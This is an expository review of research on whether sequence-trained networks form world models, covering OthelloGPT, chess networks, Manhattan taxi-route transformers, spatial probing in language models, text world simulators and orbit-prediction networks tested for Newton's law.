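Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024), in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, found evidence that the network works out the state of the board with many independent rules, each for a small part of it. In one rule, which they traced in the first two layers, the network shifts B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours" if someone has played A4 and B4 and C4 are not empty. The rule is sensible because whoever played A4 is now the opponent of the player to move, and may well have trapped the discs on B4 and C4 against one on D4. But the rule also applies when B4 or C4 belongs to the player to move. The network then takes longer to settle on the right owner,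 and other rules outweigh the mistake in later layers.

The step from the board to legal moves looks similar. There are 1,036 patterns of discs that can make a move legal, each a line of the opponent's discs with one of the mover's own at the end. Lin and colleagues found neurons in three of the later layers that detected about 75% of these patterns almost perfectly. Switching off one of these neurons usually made the corresponding move slightly less likely and hardly affected other moves. Other neurons responded mainly to how many moves the players had made, which helps predict legal moves because a corner, for example, is never legal at the start of a game. Lin and colleagues called their report interim and could not rule out that the network also contains a single compact algorithm. A follow-up, *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025),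 automated the search for neurons that follow such rules.

A board computed by heuristics can still be a world model under the conditions that Li, Viégas and Wattenberg later proposed. These conditions concern how a network represents the state and whether it uses that representation, not how it calculates it. Othello-GPT meets them because a linear probe can read the board from its activations, no equally simple reading of the move list gives the same result, and editing the represented board changes the network's predictions.

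One reader of Lin and colleagues' post also defended the network by pointing out that even an ordinary program for finding legal moves performs a long series of local checks when it runs. If a machine made all those checks at once, they would look like unrelated rules, although a few lines of code had generated them. This argument fits the neurons that detect patterns, because the rules of Othello generate all 1,036 patterns, but it fits the rule about A4 less well, because that rule is sometimes false.

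Othello-GPT probably has a good model of the state of the game and a patchy model of how moves change it. Freeborn's fractured understanding hypothesis predicts the patches, but it fits less well with how they all contribute to a single representation of the board, which the network then uses to predict moves.

### When a network needs the board

Even Othello-GPT does not rely only on its internal board to predict moves. Nanda and colleagues compared the layer at which the whole board was first correct with the layer at which the legal moves were first correct. From about the middle of the game, the moves were sometimes correct at an earlier layer than the board, and this became more common as the game went on. As the board fills up, each empty square is more likely to be a legal move, so cruder rules may be enough. The probes also became less accurate towards the end. Yet editing the network's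 internal board still worked after move 30, with 0.112 mistakes on average compared with 1.988 without the edit, so the network seems to use both the board and some shortcuts.

Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, changed the rules of Othello to see when a network forms a usable board. They trained the same kind of network on standard Othello and three simpler games. In one of these, discs never change colour, and every game fills the same chequered pattern in a different order, so a disc's colour depends only on its square. In another, players may move next to any of their own discs, and a move flips 0.27 discs on average instead of 2.2.

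Probes could read the board in every version, but each simplification made edits less effective, even in the game with fewer flips, where the legal moves still depend on the whole board. Brodjian and colleagues suggest that a network compresses its history into a board only if predicting the next move puts enough pressure on it to do so. If so, the flipping that confuses people in Othello is part of why the network learned such a usable board.

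The kind of games in the training data also matters. According to Cao and colleagues, Keyon Vafa and co-workers found in 2024 that a network trained on championship games could predict a move after one opening but reject it after another that led to the same board. When they replaced a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, most of the games it then produced were invalid. The network trained on random games did not have this problem. Experts play only a few of the legal moves, so their games contain less information about the rest.

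### Other networks and chess

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models of different designs and sizes on Othello, including GPT-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. After training on the full set of random games, every model chose an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time. After only 2 million games, the error rates were still between 7% and 17%. Earlier training on ordinary text often made the models worse. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, between 2.8% and 6.2% of their answers were wrong, even after training on the full data.

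Yuan and Søgaard also looked for a linear mapping from one model's activations to another's. The aligned activations were very similar, with scores as high as 97%. They consider this stronger evidence for an internal board than probes had given, which seems too generous. The models they compared had trained on only 20,000 games, and on random games such models still chose an illegal move at least about a quarter of the time. Models that receive the same moves could also have similar activations without representing the board. The experiment supports the view that models with different designs learn similar things, but interventions are better evidence of what they learn.

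A network can also use one internal board for several games. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained a single transformer on variants of Othello with different rules. A probe trained on one variant could be used to edit the network's internal board in another.

Chess is harder than Othello, with six kinds of piece and rules that depend on the safety of the king. *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues, 2021) inspired the Othello work by showing that a transformer trained on chess games learned to predict mostly legal moves. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) later showed that the board could be read from such a network's internal state, along with an estimate of the players' skill. As in Othello, editing this internal board led the network to make moves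 that were legal on the edited board.

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, tested chess networks much more severely. They trained 24 networks and found that high average accuracy hid many positions in which the networks broke the rules. The best network predicted legal moves 99.98% of the time on ordinary test games. They also had a program play against each network, always choosing the legal move most likely to provoke an illegal reply. The program provoked an illegal move in at least 97% of games against every network trained on random play. A network trained on 16 million human games failed in fewer than 40% of games, but it failed in 86% when the games began with 60 random moves, which led to positions people don't usually reach.

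Balogh and Jelasity found little connection in most of these networks between the board a probe could read and the move the network chose. But their probes read only the last layer. In Othello, edits often fail in late layers even when they work in earlier ones, so a board represented in an earlier layer could still have influenced the moves.

### Are illegal moves due to a wrong board?

Othello-GPT might make an illegal move because its internal board is wrong and the move would be legal on that board, or because its internal board is right but it still outputs an illegal move. Researchers could distinguish the two by checking each illegal move against the board that probes read at that moment. Lin and colleagues suggested that the errors come from rare positions that the heuristics handle badly, but left the question for later work. Nobody appears to have published this test for Othello.

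Some of Othello-GPT's illegal moves may come from an incorrect internal board. When a player has no legal move, the turn passes to the opponent, and the list of moves doesn't record the pass. Garg found that the network's top predicted move was legal 99.94% of the time overall but only 98.67% of the time after a pass. A network that missed the pass would assign every disc to the wrong player, which could explain these errors. Long games provide weaker evidence. When Cao and colleagues had the network generate 1,000 whole games by drawing moves at random from its own predictions, 885 were legal throughout.

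For chess, Balogh and Jelasity checked whether the networks' illegal moves would have been legal on the probed board. In one experiment, their program chose legal moves that made the probed board as inaccurate as possible. Even so, in the networks with the largest training sets, only 2% to 19% of the resulting illegal moves would have been legal on the probed board. The rest were illegal on both boards, so a wrong board could not explain them. For networks trained on 500,000 games, the share was 26% to 58%. With more training data, illegal moves therefore seem to come less from errors in the board and more from mistakes in choosing the move. Similarly, when adding numbers, Qwen3-4B sometimes wrote a digit that was inconsistent with the sum and the carry in its activations.

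Othello-GPT's activations also contain information about whether a move was legal. Cao and colleagues took real games, replaced one move with an illegal one and trained a linear probe to tell the two versions apart. The probe was right 89% of the time. They could also detect illegal moves better than chance without training a probe, by measuring how much the activations changed from one turn to the next. But the researchers inserted these illegal moves rather than using the network's own, and the experiments don't show that the network uses this information.

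## Street maps: good directions from an impossible city

The best chess network almost always chose legal moves in ordinary games, but an opponent could steer it into positions where it made illegal moves. This kind of gap is easier to study in a city, because the state of the system is mostly the taxi's position and anyone can compare a network's routes with a map.

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on taxi rides in Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 junctions and 9,846 stretches of street. Each ride in the training data consisted of a code for the starting junction, a code for the destination, a list of compass directions and an end marker. The networks never received the map itself. The researchers prepared three kinds of training data:

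- **Shortest routes:** 2.9 million rides, each taking the shortest path.
- **Noisy shortest routes:** 31 million rides, each taking the path that was shortest after random changes to the lengths of the streets, as if traffic had slowed some of them.
- **Random walks:** 91 million rides that wandered through the city.

By the usual tests, all three networks had learned the map. On new rides, each network's top-ranked next turn was legal nearly 100% of the time. The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest path for 97% of new pairs of starting point and destination. A linear probe could identify the current junction from each network's activations in at least 91% of cases.

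### Two tests in a city of four junctions

An imaginary city has a junction at each corner of a single block. Two-way streets run along the block's north, east and south sides, and the west side has no street.

| Junction | Legal turns |
|---|---|
| A (north-west corner) | east to B |
| B (north-east corner) | west to A, south to D |
| C (south-west corner) | east to D |
| D (south-east corner) | west to C, north to B |

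A network could track only whether the taxi was on the west or east side, and always predict "east" on the west side and "west" on the east side. Every prediction would be legal, so the network would score 100% for next turns without distinguishing A from C, even though the route "east, south" is possible from A and impossible from C.

Vafa and colleagues' distinction test checks for this failure. It takes two routes that end at different places and finds continuations that are legal after the first but not the second. The score is the share of these continuations that the network accepts after the first route and rejects after the second. A network counts as accepting a continuation if it gives every turn in it a probability above 1%.

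The compression test compares two partial routes that reach the same intersection and have the same final destination. Suppose two taxis are heading for A. One starts at C and goes east, the other starts at B and goes south, and both reach D. The same continuations are now legal for both, but if the network was trained on shortest routes, its training data doesn't include the second ride, because no shortest route from B to A starts by going south. The network might accept "north" after the first ride and reject it after the second. If its top-ranked turn after the second ride is "west", which is also legal, next-turn accuracy doesn't reveal the problem. In the test itself, the researchers sampled 30 continuations from the network after one route. The pair failed if at least one of them contained a turn that the network rejected after the other route.

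A model can have high next-turn accuracy without any knowledge of the state. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs deep, until the grid is full. A program that chose columns at random would make a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

The Manhattan networks did very differently on the three measures:

| Training routes | Legal next turns | Compression | Distinction |
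|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 10% | 20% |
| Noisy shortest | 100% | 5% | 24% |
| Random walks | 100% | 50% | 100% |

The first column is rounded, and no network was perfect. The Othello network trained on championship games failed this same compression test with a score of 0%, while the one trained on random games scored 98%. The researchers also gave language models puzzles about where three people were sitting. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single answer, but scored only 21% for compression.

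### Drawing the map

Vafa and colleagues had each network produce rides between 6,400 random pairs of junctions, then used a program to draw the street map those rides implied. When a ride followed a real street, the program drew that street. When a ride took a turn that doesn't exist, the program added a made-up street, choosing the one that let the ride continue legally for longest.

The map for the network trained on random walks contained streets labelled north-west that ran east, and streets that could exist only as flyovers above others. As a control, Vafa and colleagues put random errors into correct routes at the same rate as the network's own errors. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real Manhattan, so the network's mistakes were not just random. The researchers concluded that the network's model of the city was incoherent.

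### Wrong turns

They then tested whether the networks could cope with detours. At each move there was a fixed chance that the researchers would replace the network's choice with a random legal turn. They always left enough moves to reach the destination. The table gives the share of rides that were still valid:

| Training routes | No detours | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
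| Noisy shortest | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

When the researchers instead forced the legal turn to which the network gave the lowest probability, the network trained on random walks still completed 51% of rides at the highest detour rate.

The shortest routes in the training data averaged about 40 moves. With a 1% chance of a detour at each move, roughly a third of rides that long would include at least one detour. About a third of rides failed, which suggests that a single detour was often enough to make a ride fail.

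In the shortest-route data, every taxi is already on the best path to its destination, so there are no examples of how to get back to that path. In random walks, taxis overshoot, loop round and approach their destinations from every side, so a ride with a forced wrong turn is much like those in the training data. Quantity can't be the whole explanation, although the random walks were also the largest dataset. There were ten times as many noisy shortest routes as exact ones, and the network trained on the noisy routes was larger, yet it handled detours no better than the network trained on the exact ones.

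In this case, the network learned to recover from errors because its training data included recoveries. Engineers can aim for the same effect by adding noise to the histories a network trains on. To recover, the network only has to predict good turns from the taxi's current location, without detecting that an error occurred.

### A good map and a lost taxi

A network may contain an accurate map even when the map drawn from its routes is strange. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found one in the activations of the network trained on random walks. They could identify 99.6% of the junctions with at least 90% accuracy. Probes could also predict which junction a given turn would lead to, with 89% accuracy, even for starting junctions left out of the probes' training.

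The researchers also edited the network's internal representation of the taxi's position. They chose two junctions that were each one move from the destination but needed different turns, and replaced the activation pattern for one with the pattern for the other. The network then chose the correct turn for the new position in 93% of 200 cases. It never chose that turn without the edit, and chose it in only 8% of cases when the researchers inserted the pattern for a random junction.

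Another part of the activations worked like a compass pointing to the destination. When Beckmann and colleagues removed it, more than 99% of turns were still legal, but the share of rides that reached a distant destination fell from 94% to 23%. Another direction in the activations controlled how much the taxi wandered. Adjusting it cut the average length of successful rides from 3.7 to 1.3 times the shortest distance, though slightly fewer rides reached the destination. The network could therefore take much more direct routes than its training data had led it to produce.

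The map drawn from the network's rides contained false streets because the network's patterns for thousands of junctions overlap, lying mostly within 244 of its 1,600 dimensions. When the signal for the taxi's true position is weak, the pattern for another junction can become stronger, and the network may produce a turn that is legal at that junction but not where the taxi is. These errors happened mainly when the taxi had made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 from its destination. Such positions made up only 0.1% of those in ordinary rides but 5.4% of those in rides like the ones used to draw the map, where they accounted for 57% of the rides that left the street network. The starting points and destinations in the map test were typically 32 moves apart, compared with 9 in the training data.

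When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the network's representation of the correct position after every move, the share of rides with an illegal turn fell from 8.5% to 2.7%. Success with adversarial detours rose only from 63% to 72%, so errors in tracking position probably weren't the network's only problem. The compression score rose from 52% to 69%. In a sample of 146 pairs of routes, the network represented the shared junction correctly after both routes in every pair, including the 94 that failed the compression test. The failures came later, during long continuations. With the same routes, moving the destination from fewer than five moves away to more than 60 reduced the compression score from 98% to 17%.

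The network often corrected its own mistakes about the taxi's position. It computed the position partly from its representations of earlier positions, which could restore the right junction after a mistake. It also represented junctions with the same legal turns similarly, so confusing them often caused no immediate error in the directions.

Vafa and colleagues' conclusion holds up better for the other two networks. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 13% of junctions from their average activations in the network trained on shortest routes, and 17% in the one trained on noisy routes. Vafa and colleagues' trained probe had done far better, so the networks held some information about position, but they showed little sign of a usable map. Both had, however, learned which way to head.

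Better training narrows the gap. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained on the random-walk data for six passes instead of one. With random detours at 75% of moves, a network trained only to predict the next token then produced valid routes 85% of the time. Also training the network to predict its own next internal state raised this to 95%, and raised compression from 65% to 71%. Training it to predict several tokens ahead had the same effect on valid routes but did not improve compression.

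### Places and dates in language models

Language models learn about real places from text, usually without seeing a taxi's every turn. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran the names of tens of thousands of places through Llama-2 models and trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the activations. They did the same for the dates of historical figures, works of entertainment and news headlines. For the largest model, the table gives R², the proportion of the variation in the true values that the probe accounted for on new names:

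| Names | R² |
|---|---|
| Places around the world | 0.91 |
| Places in the United States | 0.86 |
| Places in New York City | 0.36 |
| Deaths of historical figures | 0.84 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.89 |
| News headlines | 0.75 |

More flexible probes did hardly any better. In a smaller Llama-2 model, changing the value of a single neuron altered the decade the model predicted for a song, a film and a book.

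If a model represented only which country each place is in, a probe could still predict coordinates well by learning a typical latitude and longitude for each country. To check for this, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes with one country left out at a time. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction relative to others but not in the right position. Their errors more than doubled, though the errors were still well below what chance would give. For New York boroughs, the errors were close to chance. Gurnee and Tegmark treat this as weak evidence that the model represents space itself, and they don't claim to have found a complete world model.

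Even a perfect list of every junction's latitude and longitude isn't enough to navigate by, because it doesn't show which junctions a street connects or which way traffic may go. Xia, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a small language model on this difference in *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?* They invented a city with 1,024 named places on a grid of roads one kilometre apart and trained the model on sentences giving the distance and direction between pairs of places, then on shortest routes.

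A probe could read the taxi's coordinates at every step of a route, with an average error of 3 kilometres. The researchers then took 10,000 routes the model had got right and changed the road at one important step. After the change, the model chose a possible next road only 12% of the time. It recovered more often at places where many training routes had turned. Xia and colleagues conclude that its knowledge of the roads was fragmented. But an error of 3 kilometres is three roads on this grid, so the model may also have failed to identify which road the taxi was on. Either way, coordinates that look accurate on the scale of a city can be too coarse for choosing the next turn.

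Larger models also give inconsistent results on spatial tasks. In *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?*, Li and Zhu (2026) found that Gemini solved 80–86% of small mazes when the prompt listed which cells were connected, but 16–34% when it showed the maze as a grid. Part of that difference may come from trouble reading the grid. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) found spatial information inside language models that affected their answers, but different spatial tasks shared little of it. The taxi network, by contrast, used the same representation of a junction on every ride.

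### Simulating worlds in text

A language model can also simulate an environment. For example, given a description of a room and the action "open the drawer", it predicts what happens next. *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* (2024) reported that GPT-4 correctly predicted at most 59.9% of non-trivial changes. At that accuracy, if each step depends on the one before, the probability of getting ten steps in a row right is 0.599¹⁰, or about 0.6%.

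Newer models still often fail on hard versions of this task. *GlobeBench* (Saban, Bannur et al., 2026) tested 20 models on 1,632 tasks in which the model had to predict an environment's response from everything that had happened so far. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 49.6%, and 631 of the tasks were not solved by any model. These tasks differ from those given to GPT-4, so comparing the two scores doesn't measure progress. Accuracy was lower when actions affected more of the environment, which is when a simulator most needs to track the whole state.

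Training a model on a particular environment greatly improves its predictions of that environment. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 40,000 recorded sessions of ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. It predicted the next state exactly 99.9% of the time, compared with 77% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 given three examples. They also had AI agents carry out tasks in the game as simulated by the trained model, then replayed the agents' actions in the real game. The replays succeeded 96% as often as agents playing the real game directly. For a simulated online shop the figure was 67%, largely because the model couldn't predict what a search would return.

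As with the taxis, it mattered whose behaviour the training data recorded. Li and colleagues trained two simulators of a game about science experiments, one only on sessions played by GPT-4o and the other on the same number of sessions played by four different agents. They tested both with GPT-4o-mini, a weaker agent that had supplied none of the data and often strayed from the task. When the actions it chose in a simulator were replayed in the real game, they succeeded 49% as often as its direct attempts at the game if they came from the first simulator, and 81% as often if they came from the second. For the four agents that had supplied the varied data, the second simulator was no better on average.

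## Orbits: accurate prediction without the law of gravity

The routes in the training data largely determined whether a network learned a usable map of Manhattan. Data on planetary motion raise another question, because they support two good descriptions, Kepler's ellipses and Newton's gravitational force. The ellipses are enough to predict where the planets will appear, but the force also explains the tides and the path of a cannonball. A network that predicts the planets' positions well might contain something like Kepler's description, something like Newton's, or neither.

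### Ten million solar systems

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets. The simulation ignored the planets' pull on one another, so every planet followed an exact ellipse. The network received the positions of the star and planets at regular intervals of either a week or six months and had to predict the next positions. The researchers divided a range of 100 astronomical units (one unit is the distance from the Earth to the Sun) into 7,000 bins and represented each coordinate by the token for its bin.

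On new solar systems, the network's predictions had an R² above 0.9999, but most planets hardly move in a week, so a high R² is easier to get than it seems. A program that just repeats the planet's last position is a better baseline. A hundred steps ahead, the network's squared error was about a thousandth of that program's.

### The inductive bias probe

To test whether the network had learned Newton's law of gravity, Vafa and colleagues developed the inductive bias probe. They fine-tune the network, training it a little further on a small new task, and then examine its predictions for cases it hasn't seen. A network that works from the true state of the system should make the same prediction for any two inputs that lead to the same state.

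The simplest system the researchers tried was a walk along a short row of positions. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025) describes it as a frog on a row of lily pads that calls out "right", "left" or "stay" as it moves. If the frog starts on the first pad, the calls "right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both leave it on the second. The researchers gave every pad a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tuned the network on some labelled sequences of calls. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels. One score measures how consistently the network gives the same answer to sequences that end on the same pad, and another measures how well it tells different pads apart. Both run from 0 (no information) to 1 (perfect). The second is needed because a network that always answered 1 would get a perfect score on the first.

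With five pads, a transformer trained on such walks always predicted a legal next move, but scored only 0.48 for treating the same pad consistently and 0.68 for telling pads apart. With two or three pads, the networks scored much higher.

A planet's state is its position and velocity relative to the star, plus the two masses. Vafa and colleagues made 100 small datasets in which the answer was always a weighted sum of these numbers, and fine-tuned the orbit network on each. They compared the results with an "oracle", a simple model that received the state directly. The network often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for nearly identical ones. The results were similar when they trained a new network on pairs of bodies with similar masses and gave it two correct answers from each orbit.

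### Five formulas for one force

A more direct test was to fine-tune the network to predict the gravitational force between a planet and its star, which Newton's law gives as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The researchers supplied 1% of the true forces along the orbits of the eight planets in our solar system. The network's predictions for the rest were poor.

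They then fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in about 10,000 solar systems. A planet's path reveals the mass of its star but almost nothing about the planet's own mass, because light and heavy planets fall in the same way. They therefore included two correct answers from every system in the test. The remaining answers then depended only on distance. For example, if the force is 8 units at one distance, it is 2 units at twice that distance.

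To see what rule the predictions followed, Vafa and colleagues used symbolic regression, a computer search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. The search could combine the masses and the distance using addition, multiplication, inverses, exponentials, sines and cosines. They ran it on five samples of the network's predictions and got five different formulas, including these:

| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant |
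|---|---|
| True law | m₁m₂ / r² |
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |

Three of the five formulas don't include the distance. The same search found Newton's law every time when the researchers ran it on the oracle's predictions. The data and the search were therefore good enough to reveal the law, although the oracle had an easier task because it didn't have to infer the state.

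Vafa and colleagues concluded that the network behaves as if it used a different law for each sample. The formulas are strong evidence that its predictions don't follow the inverse-square law, but weaker evidence that it contains five other laws. All five samples came from one fine-tuned network, and a formula search returns a formula even when no short one fits well. In that case, a slightly different sample can easily change which formula it returns.

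The researchers also gave three leading language models of the time (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) a list of 450 positions with the force at ten of them. The prompt mentioned a planet orbiting a sun but did not say that the numbers were forces. Most of the models' predictions for the other positions were poor, even though such models train on a great deal of text about Newton's law.

### Boards with the same legal moves

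The same probe gave a surprising result for Othello. The researchers assigned each board a random label and checked whether the model gave the same answer for different move orders that led to the same board.

| Transformer | Same board, same answer | Different boards, different answers |
|---|---|---|
| No Othello training | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Trained on Othello | 0.70 | 0.62 |

Learning to predict Othello moves left the first score unchanged and lowered the second. The trained network was especially likely to confuse boards that had the same legal moves. The second score was 0.46 for those pairs and 0.63 for pairs with different legal moves. Four other network designs showed the same pattern. When the researchers fine-tuned networks to reproduce the whole board, the incorrect boards often still had the right legal moves.

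This need not conflict with the experiments in which probes read the board from Othello-GPT and edits to the represented board changed the predicted moves. A network can represent the whole board and still rely mostly on the parts that affect legal moves when it learns something new from 100 examples. Random labels are also an odd thing to learn about boards, and a network that represented all 64 squares accurately might well give similar answers to similar boards, which would lower its second score.

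Another of Vafa and colleagues' results supports this reading. With more fine-tuning data, the Othello-trained transformer correctly identified which colour had more discs 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for a transformer with no prior Othello training. What the first network had learned about the board was therefore useful for more than predicting legal moves.

*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) traces the preference for legal moves to the training signal. Training to reduce the error on the next move directly reinforces only information about squares that affect that move. A network learns about the other squares indirectly, for example because information about them helps it predict later moves.

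### Neighbouring places, unrelated symbols

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, studied why the orbit network had failed and found that three changes to its design made a large difference. The first concerns the 7,000 bins. Before training, nothing in the network indicates that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501, because each bin is represented by an unrelated list of random numbers. The network has to learn the order of the bins from the orbits.

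Liu and colleagues examined the network that Vafa's team had released. A linear probe on its representations of the bins recovered their true positions with an R² of about 0.86, so the representations preserved the broad order of the bins but captured the detail poorly. When the researchers plotted a circular orbit as the network represented it, the points formed four fuzzy clouds. They argued that a network can't calculate an inverse-square force without accurate distances.

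This is plausible but not certain, since the same network predicted positions extremely well. It may compute distances in later layers, or store them in a form that a linear probe can't detect. Linear probes for black and white discs failed on Othello-GPT for a similar reason.

To see what a good map requires, Liu and colleagues trained small networks on simple waves and varied the number of bins V and the number of training tokens D. The error in the map followed

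1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15.

By this formula, doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. Using fewer bins was the most effective remedy, but very wide bins make the predictions coarse. The alternative is to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers, so nearby places are close together from the start.

### When a network feeds on its own predictions

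Vafa and colleagues had tried ordinary numbers, which worked worse than bins. Liu and colleagues identified error accumulation as the cause. To predict many steps ahead, a network has to use its own predictions as input, so an error at one step affects the next. Training doesn't prepare it for this, because the history it receives during training is always correct.

Suppose a network adds an error of 0.001 at every step and enlarges any error already in its input by 10%. After 50 steps the total error is about 1.16, over a thousand times the error of a single step. If the network instead shrinks existing errors by 10%, the total never exceeds 0.01. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, a network trained on exact histories predicted the orbit well at first, but its predictions later had the planet falling into the sun or flying off into space. Bins limit this error growth because every prediction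 must be one of a fixed set of values.

Their remedy was to add random noise to the positions in the training history while keeping the correct next position as the target:

error = Σ ‖rᵢ₊₁ − f(rᵢ + σεᵢ, …, r₀ + σε₀)‖².

Here r is a true position, f is the network, each ε is a fresh random shift and σ sets the size of the shifts. Copying the errors in the history now makes the network less accurate. It does better by estimating the orbit from the scattered points and predicting the next point on that orbit, so when its own predictions drift later, it tends to correct them. A moderate noise level of 0.1 worked best, since more noise obscured the orbit. At every dataset size, the networks that used ordinary numbers with suitable noise predicted better than the best networks with bins.

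Noise has the same effect on the orbit model as random walks had on the taxi network, and again no part of the model has to detect an error.

A network may even contain, but not use, a quantity that would reveal the drift. In *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts*, Bao (2026) trained three networks on video of a frictionless pendulum and found a quantity in each that closely tracked the pendulum's energy. It stayed almost constant, as energy should, while the network received real frames, but drifted once the network had only its own predictions to work from. Pushing it back towards its starting value at every step reduced the error over 50 steps by about 3%. Random corrections of the same kind usually increased the error, although in one network a few worked better than the real correction.

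### Two positions or a hundred

The third change was to shorten the history the network could use, known as its context. Newton's laws need surprisingly little of it. Two recent positions show how fast a planet is moving and in what direction, and gravity supplies the bend in its path:

next position ≈ 2 × (current position) − (previous position) + Δt² × a,

where Δt is the time between positions. The acceleration a points towards the star and has strength GM/r², where M is the star's mass. In Liu and colleagues' simulations GM was 1 and Δt was 0.2. Take a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1 that was at (0.9801, −0.1987) and is now at (1, 0). Without gravity, it would continue in a straight line to (1.0199, 0.1987). Gravity moves it 0.04 towards the star, to (0.9799, 0.1987), and the true next position is (0.9801, 0.1987).

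A network given a hundred past positions can also make the prediction without calculating a force. If the star's position is known, three numbers describe the ellipse: its size, how elongated it is and which way it points. The network can estimate these from the past positions and continue the curve.

Liu and colleagues trained networks with different context lengths and looked for both kinds of quantity with linear probes. They tried the activations at many points in each network and reported the best R²:

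| What the probe reads | Context of 2 positions | Context of 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Strength and direction of the force | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| Size, shape and orientation of the ellipse | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

An R² of 0.9 leaves a hundred times as much variation unexplained as 0.999, so the two networks seem to represent the orbit differently. They also differ in accuracy, where the network with the longer context does better. One likely reason is that after a small error, the last two positions fit a slightly different orbit just as well, while a longer history still contains evidence of the original orbit.

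The probes don't show that the networks use these quantities. Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, trained networks to predict physical systems, including a pendulum and a planetary system. In both, a linear probe could read the energy, but the energy had no effect on the next prediction. For the pendulum, the probe had an R² of 1.00, yet replacing the energy with the value from another state changed the prediction no more than a random edit did. A network is more likely to use force, because the next position depends on it directly. To test this, one could change the force in the activations and check whether the planet's path bends by the amount Newton's law predicts, but Liu and colleagues used only probes.

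### Who supplied the law?

The conference abstract of *From Kepler to Newton* presents the three assumptions as simple and general. Nearby places should have similar representations, small disturbances shouldn't ruin a prediction, and the recent past should matter most. None includes gravity or the square of a distance, so the networks still had to learn from the data how the force varies with position.

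However, the third assumption contains more physics than it appears to, because Newton's equation of motion requires exactly two positions. Someone who didn't know the equation would probably choose the context length that gave the best predictions, a long one, and end up with the ellipse. The researchers also acknowledge that they had to know about force to train a probe for it.

The simulations also helped because every star had the same mass, so the same distance always meant the same acceleration. In Vafa and colleagues' data, the stars ranged from half to five times the mass of the Sun. Two positions give a planet's velocity but not its star's mass, so a network limited to two couldn't determine how sharply the path should bend. It would need at least a third position to measure the bending.

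Networks recover laws best when designers build in even more of the physics. Vafa and colleagues point to work by Pablo Lemos and co-workers, who recovered the law of gravity from a network with Newton's laws of motion built in. *Recovering Irreducible Three-Body Interactions with Lagrangian Neural Networks* (2026) did something similar for a force that depends on three bodies at once. Its network predicted the forces on unseen paths with an error of 2.1%.

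Smaller hints can improve a model's predictions without leading it to the law of gravity. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) trained transformers almost identical to Vafa's and had some of them also predict angular momentum, a quantity that stays constant as a planet speeds up near its star and slows down further away. The extra task cut the squared error on generated orbits from 0.86 to 0.14, averaged over five training runs. They also fine-tuned nine variants to predict forces and scored the predicted directions from 1 (exactly right) to −1 (exactly opposite). The ordinary network averaged 0.34 and the best variant 0.54, so even the best variant's directions were often far from correct.

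There is also evidence that networks can learn some physical laws with much less help. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, adapted six video-generating models to show a hanging lamp during an earthquake, and trained them only to reproduce the videos. A pendulum takes longer to complete a wider swing, about 7% longer at 60 degrees than at 10. This effect contributed less than 1% of the squared motion in the training videos, but five of the six models reproduced it. Most of them left the lamp hanging in mid-air when given a single picture of it held at 60 degrees, but continued the motion correctly when given two seconds of a real swing. A model can therefore follow a law once the motion is under way and still fail to work out the starting state. The tests measured only the motion in the videos, so they don't show whether the models compute anything like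 a force.

### Is Kepler's description already understanding?

In *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, Ziming Liu argues that a system can have more than one valid world model. Newton's formulas, for instance, work well at everyday speeds but fail near the speed of light. Liu also suggests that the network Vafa's team trained had learned Kepler's description. That goes beyond the evidence, because Liu and colleagues probed for ellipses in their own networks, which used ordinary numbers and simpler data.

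On Freeborn's account, a network that represents the ellipse and derives positions from it would have some understanding of the planet's path, because it treats those positions as consequences of a single geometric model. It would still lack Newton's reductive understanding. Vafa told MIT that Kepler's and Newton's models both worked well on the same task, but "What Newton offered was ideas that were able to generalize to new tasks."

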